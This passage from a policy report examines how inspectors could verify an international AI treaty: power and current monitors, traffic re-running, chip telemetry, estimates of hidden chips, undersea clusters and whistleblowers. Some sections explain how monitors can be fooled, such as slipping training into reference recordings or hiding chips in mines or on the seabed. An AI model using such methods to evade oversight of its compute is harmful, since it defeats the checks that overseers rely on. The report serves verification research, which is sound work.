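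*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this by modelling only the permitted work, which was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The experiment used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to five-second windows of current from the permitted work, then used it to score how unusual each new window was. The alarm threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate recording of permitted work.

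The model was given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor depends on reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If the recordings leave out a permitted activity, the mistake is obvious. When they included no idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can fail without any sign of trouble. Once training makes up 5% of the recording that sets the threshold, the threshold rises to the level of training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of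 permitted work, detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a simple test with known training would not have exposed the problem.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. The monitor missed all 188 episodes when the recording used to set the threshold included idle time but the recordings the model learned from did not. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. A joint successor would make this easier because both parties would know what the permitted system was and could make the recordings together.

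False alarms would also be a problem at large sites. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or find a way to measure many at once, which Kimpson did not test. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be a fault or a harmless software change.

### Recording traffic and re-running work

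The traffic that reveals a training run stays on a data centre's internal network and, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, isn't visible from outside. Inspectors therefore need recording devices inside the building. Cankaya's scheme would put one on each link into a group of chips. It involves hashing the traffic and re-running random samples of it, and it also limits leaks of weights.

To make the re-runs exact, the operator logs the model, software, type of chip and number of requests processed together, since all affect the output. In an isolated room on the site, three computers, one trusted by each party and one by a third state, repeat the calculation and compare their results with the recorded output. The verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

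If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different output, or the three computers' outputs don't match, the parties investigate.

Ordinary, untrusted AI chips can do the heavy calculation, because a small, simple computer holds the recorded output and compares it with their results. A chip without access to the recorded output can't fake a match. Both sides still have to inspect the glass splitters and one-way links that carry the data. Sampling limits the work, because the number of checks needed for a given level of confidence doesn't grow with the size of the site.

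Re-running declared work doesn't reveal work that the operator never declared. Baker and colleagues would therefore add up the declared work and compare it with the site's expected total, estimated with sensors such as power meters. If the two are close enough, too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. At practical speeds, a run of GPT-4's size takes about 14 million, so inspectors could rule one out by accounting for a little over 80% of the total. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, they would have to account for 99%. An operator could also spread a run over several months to leave a smaller gap in each. The power measurements on the A100 suggest that this accounting isn't yet precise enough.

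Limiting the connections between chips avoids some of these difficulties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links out of it. Even if each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a group needs to send out only about one megabyte a second. Training a trillion-weight model across several groups would normally require exchanging about two terabytes at every step, which would take 23 days at one megabyte a second. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 12 years for a training run the size of GPT-4's, but only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

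Inspectors could enforce such a limit by checking cables, without access to anyone's code. According to the report, the limit would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

### Readings and security features inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine standard readings that chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised work. These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a state could report false ones. The method would need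 tamper-proof hardware to be useful between rivals.

Built-in security features can stop a chip from starting with unapproved software and keep a signed log of what it runs. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but both rivals would have to trust the chip's designer, its factory and their suppliers. Existing features don't justify that trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have already broken Nvidia's protected computing mode at low cost, and that Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. Cankaya advises against trying to build advanced chips that both rivals can trust. Nuclear arms control researchers worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

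In their February 2026 tests, Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that remain useful when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer it is attached to. Inspectors send the chip a task and time the answer. One task is to find an input x for which

H(x) < T

where H is a hash function and T is a target chosen by the inspectors. If a random input succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p attempts on average, while inspectors can check the answer with a single hash. A chip that spends half its capacity on something else takes about twice as long. Another task consists of steps that the chip has to do in order, so that extra processors don't help. The remaining tests use large matrix multiplications, which make up over 90% of the arithmetic in language models, and the speed of reading data from the chip's own memory.

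Other work running on a chip changed its response times enough to reveal patterns of use. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indications, not proof. The tests show that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing. They would work better for chips that are supposed to be idle than for converted chips, which would have to interrupt their work for the joint system in order to answer.

### Detecting an old model

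Most of these methods are designed to detect training. Secretly running an old national model on converted chips is harder to detect, because the joint successor's ordinary work is also inference.

| Method | Can it expose training? | Can it expose an old model being run? | What inspectors must trust | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | Yes, if the rhythm is clear | No | Their own meter | Simulation |
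| Current probe | Yes | Not tested | Their own probe and the reference recordings | One chip |
| Slow links between groups | It makes large runs impractical | No | The cabling | Proposal |
| Recording and re-running | Yes | Yes, if all traffic is recorded | Their own computers and the optical parts | Design, with some parts tested |
| Built-in readings | Yes | No | The chip and its software | Up to eight chips |
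| Built-in security features | In principle | In principle | The chip's makers and suppliers | On sale, but already broken |
| Timed tasks | Only that the chip is busy | Only that the chip is busy | Their own clock | Laboratory tests |

Chip-hour accounting is also much less effective here. If inspectors account for 99% of the work of 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1% is the work of 1,000 chips, enough to run 40 copies of a trillion-weight model all month. Kimpson's method might flag an old model whose size or design differed from the joint model's, but the experiment included only one language model, so it provides no evidence on this.

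Re-running the calculation is the only method that identifies the model directly. If the operator declares that an answer came from the joint successor, the three computers repeat the calculation with that model's registered weights. An old model would almost never produce exactly the same output. Cankaya would extend this to a list of approved models and count the use of any other model as a violation.

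The check works only on traffic that passes through the recording devices. MIRI's defences would let through a few kilobits a second, which is too slow to steal a large model, but at four bytes per token, 5 kilobits a second could carry about 13 million tokens of an old model's answers a day. The limit would therefore have to be much lower for converted chips than for protecting weights.

### How ready the methods are

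Physical inspection is the only part of verification that states could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to check that none leave. It estimates that most technical methods need years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about the long run. They found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they list sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted computers for the analysis and pilot programmes among the things still needed.

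The 2026 experiments showed that outside sensors can detect training on a single chip even when someone tries to disguise it. But they involved at most eight chips in one machine, far short of a pilot on full racks, let alone a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could install on existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. The design is still a working draft, and it leaves open how to install the recording devices securely and power them.

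If rivals signed an agreement soon, they would be wise to disconnect and seal most of their chips first. They could then release the chips to the joint system in batches, as the monitoring was shown to work on earlier batches. This would be expensive, because sealed chips do no useful work and lose value as newer ones appear, but the rivals would not have to rely on the least tested methods from the first day.

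## Estimates of how much computing power could stay hidden

Inspectors can monitor what chips compute only at sites they know about. Analysts can estimate how many chips might be elsewhere in two ways. They can subtract the number of chips they can trace from the number that factories have made, which gives an upper limit on the hidden total. Or they can work out how large a site could be before a search would find it.

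### Subtracting traced chips from production

Koopmanschap and Barten did the subtraction for the end of 2025, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales and ownership from company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports. Their figures for "chips" are in H100-equivalents.

| Group | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All leading AI chips made | 20.2 | 100% |
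| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese owners, not separated by company | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million in the last two rows, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

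Nobody has done the further work, and a million is no larger than the errors in the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 it fixed a mistake that had inflated the "other" group by about that much. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the high end of most of its sales estimates is about twice the low end. The database covers only the five largest chip designers. It also does not subtract chips that have gone out of service, so an owner could say that hidden chips had failed and been scrapped. Chips in transit are another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were already running.

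The total is also out of date. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives about 20 million for late 2025, but says the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, about 2.5-fold a year, it will be around 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's own chips alone at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If 5% of the total remained untraceable, the ceiling on hidden chips would rise from one million to 2.5 million.

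Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15% of the 20.2 million, though it was looking only for the largest sites. In an agreement between rivals, the owner might be the one hiding the chips.

The same percentage error could hide more computing power in a country with more chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, 5% of the stock would be 720,000 in the United States and 100,000 in China. China would therefore have good reason to ask the United States for tighter accounting than it offered itself.

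### Smuggling as a test of the accounting

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling has tested how well chips can be accounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations covered just under 300,000.

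Epoch AI estimated the total number of diverted chips in two ways. It first took the alleged cases, allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, and assumed that journalists and authorities had detected about 25% of the diverted chips, which gave 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For example, the detection rate is partly based on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

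Some of the evidence came from comparing records that should match. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar gap in trade data for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Treaty inspectors could make the same comparisons, but they might discover missing hardware late. In recent cases, investigators reconstructed the shipments months or years afterwards, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for stopping chip trafficking with authorisation over mobile networks.

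Estimates of China's whole stock are no more precise. The 1.12 million in the table excludes smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but this includes computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

Beijing may know where the smuggled chips are and could declare them all. But if it declared 300,000, American inspectors couldn't tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or 1.3 million chips short.

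### Why new chips are easier to track

Chips not yet made are a much smaller problem. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few plants could register each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests banning the production of AI chips if tracking fails. Inspectors would still have to check that the plants made only other kinds of chip.

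Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would be enough today, because an advanced chip factory is too large and complex to build in secret. China's Huawei has its own supply chain, which accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Inspectors could work in its factories too, but for chips made in earlier years they would have to rely on Chinese production records.

Existing chips have already passed through server builders, resellers and cloud companies that had no duty to report where the chips went. Fast growth reduces this problem. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old, so registering new chips from a year before signing would cover 60% of the stock on the day of signing. Starting two years before would cover 84%. Governments could begin registration before agreeing on dismantlement. Chips that escaped registration would also become less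 useful with age. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip to train the largest models about four years after its release.

### How detection weakens with size

Anyone searching for existing chips has to look for the buildings that house them. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten found for sites of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Constant power use | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Data centres worldwide using at least this much power |
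|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, by their power use | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone | 10,000 to 30,000 |

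Cooling equipment makes the largest of these sites recognisable. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need tall arrays of cooling towers, which are unusual beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of long metal cooling units outside as a hospital. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by the kind of air conditioning used in 43% of American commercial buildings.

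The results of Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier, a 2025 program that searches satellite images, fit this pattern. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better.

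A search must also avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. The United States has about six million commercial buildings, so a search that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 6,000 false leads.

Satellite images are most useful for very large sites. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) concentrated on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings without clear outward signs. At the large sites, an analyst can pick out rows of backup generators, electrical substations and the round fans of cooling towers, but not the number or type of chips inside. The images also show construction over time, and FAS found that company announcements about two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, didn't always match the work on the ground. Archived images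 could also help inspectors find buildings that went up before an agreement.

Electricity records provide a separate check, if the power company cooperates. A data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors would have to visit a suspicious site to find out what it was.

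The limit of detection is set by how many megawatts a site uses, so the computing power that can stay hidden grows as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power per watt of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. A building that could run 10,000 H100-equivalents on 10 megawatts could run 20,000 on the same power with chips designed 2.7 years later.

### What deliberate concealment changes

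These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. A state could put its chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory and generate the electricity on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from cooling machinery in an underground site, but only from nearby, so inspectors would already need to suspect the site. The operator could also dampen the vibrations.

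Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records, since a site that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If each method missed 30% of sites and the misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 9%. But a determined state would hide its computers from both methods at once, for example by putting a cluster in a mine with its own generator.

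A declared data centre is another good place to hide chips. A thousand undeclared chips at a site with 100,000 declared ones would add about 1% to its power use and would hardly change how it looked from above. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such buildings for hidden rooms and asking suppliers about the other specialised components that data centres buy, which a state might forget to hide.

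Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A MIRI researcher's personal guess, made without a calculation, is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents in total would escape an agreement with strong inspections.

The guess is similar to figures others have assumed. The AI Futures Project's plan treats 1.5% as manageable, which would be 300,000 out of 20 million H100-equivalents, and the 5% limit in its later scenario would be a million. None of these figures comes from an actual search. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the only one based on real evasion, but it covers a trade ban enforced without inspectors in China, so a treaty with inspection rights should allow less evasion.

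### Data centres under the sea

A state might try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether this could work for 100,000 H100-equivalents. Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each. Existing types of undersea cable could supply the power, and seawater would cool the chips.

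Repairs are the main obstacle. Technicians at large clusters often have to unplug, clean and replace optical connections by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a training run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, compared with every three hours for Meta's much smaller Llama 3 run. The operator could install many spare chips and connections, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

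Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. Satellites can measure the temperature of the sea surface, but currents carry the heat away. The warming is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the waste heat in watts, c the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster, and d the depth of water through which the heat mixes. Teague and colleagues take a demanding case for the operator, with 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a depth of 10 metres. With c at 4 million joules, a current of 0.17 metres a second limits the warming to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake, the warming could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, so sheltered water would be a poor choice.

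Underwater microphones could probably pick up the hum of the capsules' transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

Construction of an undersea cluster is easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Tracking ships would miss a cluster completed before the agreement, though later repair visits might reveal it. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or a disguised factory would be an easier place to cheat, which seems right given how much harder it is to build and maintain a cluster at sea.

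### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater could avoid having a large site by dividing the chips among many ordinary buildings. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so the cheater could collect thousands of chips in smaller groups and train one model across them over the internet. The draft prohibits this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

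MIRI's researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. Based on the results, MIRI added a second limit to the draft, which also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 of Nvidia's older A100s, with some 4,000 gigabytes between them, stay within the computing limit, but the memory limit allows only 16. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and means the training would need five times as many sites.

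A network of scattered chips would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. If each site had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 10% with 100 sites and nearly 100% with 10,000. Scattering the chips therefore hides them from satellites but involves many more people, any of whom might talk. Finding one site wouldn't necessarily reveal the others, because the operator could disguise the connections between them.

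These difficulties mostly disappear for an owner who has kept a finished model. Each site could run its own copy without exchanging data with the others, and a few sites and a small staff could be enough. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which is well under the memory limit.

### Hidden clusters and hidden drives

Even a small cluster is detectable in principle, since a hundred H100s use about 100 kilowatts day and night, and somebody has to buy, cool and repair them. An unplugged drive can hold a complete model without using electricity or giving off heat. Inspectors couldn't estimate the number of hidden drives by subtracting those they had traced from the number produced, because factories sell hundreds of millions a year and nobody registers them. Even if the owner loaded the copy onto chips, the physical signs could be slight, because a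 compressed model with a trillion weights needs only seven H100s, which together use about as much power as a home car charger.

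## What staff, informants and interviews can reveal

A hidden drive holding a copy of an AI system gives off no heat for inspectors to detect, but people had to order the copy, make it and look after it. Any of them could report it as a whistleblower, reveal it by accident in an interview, or become an informant for a rival's intelligence service.

One engineer's testimony can reveal an undeclared copy, but a thousand engineers saying they know of none is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the owner may not have told them.

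### Whistleblowers and spies

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. The sample includes only people who reported something, so it can't show how many others knew and kept quiet. Most cases were also American. An engineer who told a rival power about a secret state project would probably face prosecution for espionage.

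MIRI's draft treaty includes measures to reduce that risk. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, *Article X* would have the parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents, and treat unauthorised disclosure of their identities as a treaty violation. Credible information could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

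Staff would also need a way to report directly to the inspectors. In half of Beri and Baker's cases, the first report went to someone inside the organisation, who in a state-run violation could be one of the people responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, and letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence. An engineer who knows of eleven copies, for example, can tell that the declaration is false only if they know it lists ten.

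Informants are hard to keep anonymous when few people share the secret. If only five people know about a drive, an inspection of the right building puts all five under suspicion. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) looks for a reporting system that lets auditors act on reports while any individual can still deny having sent one.

Inspectors would also have to rule out invented reports. If they had recorded a digital fingerprint of each piece of the model before its deletion, they could later ask the informant for a few randomly chosen pieces and check them against the fingerprints. Only someone with access to a surviving copy could supply matching pieces.

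Spying doesn't depend on the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and defectors were important in the Iraqi and Soviet weapons cases. However, a government may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing the source, so a discovery might convince only the government that made it.

### Interviews, auditors and employment records

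*Article IX* of the same draft suggests three ways to verify that banned AI research has ended: interviewing researchers who used to do such work or now work in related fields, monitoring their jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors permanently in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The inspectorate would report the results to the treaty's executive council and keep as much sensitive information confidential as it could.

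Interviews work best when many people must give consistent accounts. Inspectors could separately ask everyone who ran a company's storage systems how many backups existed, then compare the answers with each other and with the access logs. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect other secrets. One proposal would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors, but the researcher would then be much less likely to answer honestly.

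Government inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for auditing AI organisations. Auditors can watch an organisation closely this way, but only if it has been declared.

Employment records could help reveal a secret training project, because it needs people with rare skills and their absence elsewhere may be noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a secret programme. A note to *Article IX* cites David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include employment monitoring, and both come from MIRI. Employment monitoring would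 not help inspectors find a hidden drive, because the person guarding it needs no knowledge of AI.

### Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), another MIRI paper, has the fullest list of such methods. Scher sorts 28 mechanisms by target and ranks them within each group.

| Target | Number | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
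| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled work environments |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Limiting chips to approved models |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secret |

The ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits. The other mechanisms for covert projects, in order, are intelligence gathering on known targets, intelligence gathering to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, and lie detection. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective in this group, and both could start without new technology. The group is also the most relevant to a hidden copy, since the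 other three groups of mechanisms mostly concern organisations and chips that inspectors already know about.

Loss of privacy is one of the drawbacks Scher weighs. A whistleblower channel intrudes on almost nobody, but monitoring software on researchers' computers, or a ban on personal devices at work, would affect everyone in a high-risk organisation. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression. The researchers who matter to the most advanced AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

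Lie detectors would do particular harm in a group that large. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 researchers are hiding something, and that a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 8 liars and 999 honest researchers. Scher thinks even a weak test could prompt further investigation, but here more than 99% of the people investigated would be innocent.

### How many people must know

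The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people are involved. At a rough estimate, keeping a drive might take five people: an official to order it, one or two engineers to make the copy, and a couple of guards.

Running the model on a small hidden cluster might involve about 50 people, including technicians, security staff and those who use its answers. Builders and electricians might not need to know what the site was for.

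Training a new model takes far more people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A reasonable estimate is 1,000 people, though a secret project would try to manage with fewer.

If each of n people has a probability p of reporting the secret in any one year, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it within t years is

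1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

The table gives the probability of at least one report in ten years. For five people who each have a 1% chance of reporting in any year, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%.

| Violation | People | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 2.45 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drive | 5 | 0.02% | 1% | 39% |
| Running a model | 50 | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| Training a new one | 1,000 | 4% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

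The two lower values of p come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which uses a slightly different formula. Grimes estimated them from secrets that came out, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme and flawed forensic work at the FBI, by assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it was exposed. The PRISM estimate is probably too low, because it counts all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret. But the sample omits secrets that never came out, which biases the estimates upward. The 1% figure is my own assumption about what rewards and asylum might achieve.

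The weakest assumption is that people decide independently whether to report. A state would choose people for their loyalty, watch them all, and perhaps threaten their families, so if one keeps quiet, the others probably will too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group is perfectly loyal, and otherwise each member has a 2% yearly chance of reporting. The average yearly chance is still 1% per person, but the probability that a group of 50 leaks within ten years falls from 99% to 50%. Adding more people from the same group would hardly raise it. But a purge or a change of government might lead several people to talk at once.

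Reporting a secret doesn't always expose it. Over about five years, the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors several hundred letters about the laboratory's methods, but they ignored the letters.

By the same calculation, silence is weak evidence against a hidden drive. If inspectors initially think there is a 50% chance that a copy exists, ten years without a report should lower that only to 38%, even assuming the 1% figure and full independence. For a hidden cluster known to 50 people, the same silence would lower it from 50% to less than 1%.

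### Can a skill be uninvented?

People also keep knowledge that no inspector can delete. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best-known argument that such knowledge can still be lost. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they learn by practice or from someone who already has it. If weapons designers stop working and train no successors, their tacit knowledge is lost when they die, and a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

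MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mainly historical. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Designers at the two main American weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs with up to a million lines of code could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

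The Soviet case is ambiguous, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took years. There is also some evidence against the argument. In an experiment run by an American weapons laboratory from 1964 to 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used public information to produce a credible bomb design, though nobody built it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a disarmed world the former nuclear powers would keep plans ready for rapid rearmament. If so, they would have good reason to maintain the skills.

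*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of skill as only one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons. That seems a better guide for AI, where skills are unlikely to fade fast enough for their loss alone to matter.

### Why AI skills would last

Much of the skill in AI is already written down. A training program consists of instructions that a computer can carry out exactly, whereas a bomb design still needs people who can machine and assemble the parts. Thousands of papers and many open-weight models are public. Some tacit knowledge remains, especially in running very large training jobs and judging which ideas will work at scale. Scher cites developers' reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Losing this knowledge would slow a secret project, but probably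 not stop it.

The settlement would also preserve the skills needed to build national AI systems. Nuclear disarmament could leave weapons designers with nothing to design, but a joint successor to the national AI systems would employ many of the same researchers on much the same work, and they could take what they learned back to a national project. However, each side would also get to know the other's leading experts and might notice if some of them left.

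Limits on computing power would not end research either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used for the experiments in each one's original paper. About two-thirds used fewer than 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared facilities, and about half needed no more than eight. A quarter required almost no total computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for testing.

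These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each innovation took more computing power in total. The hardware used was also roughly doubling each year, and on that trend the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to use them more efficiently.

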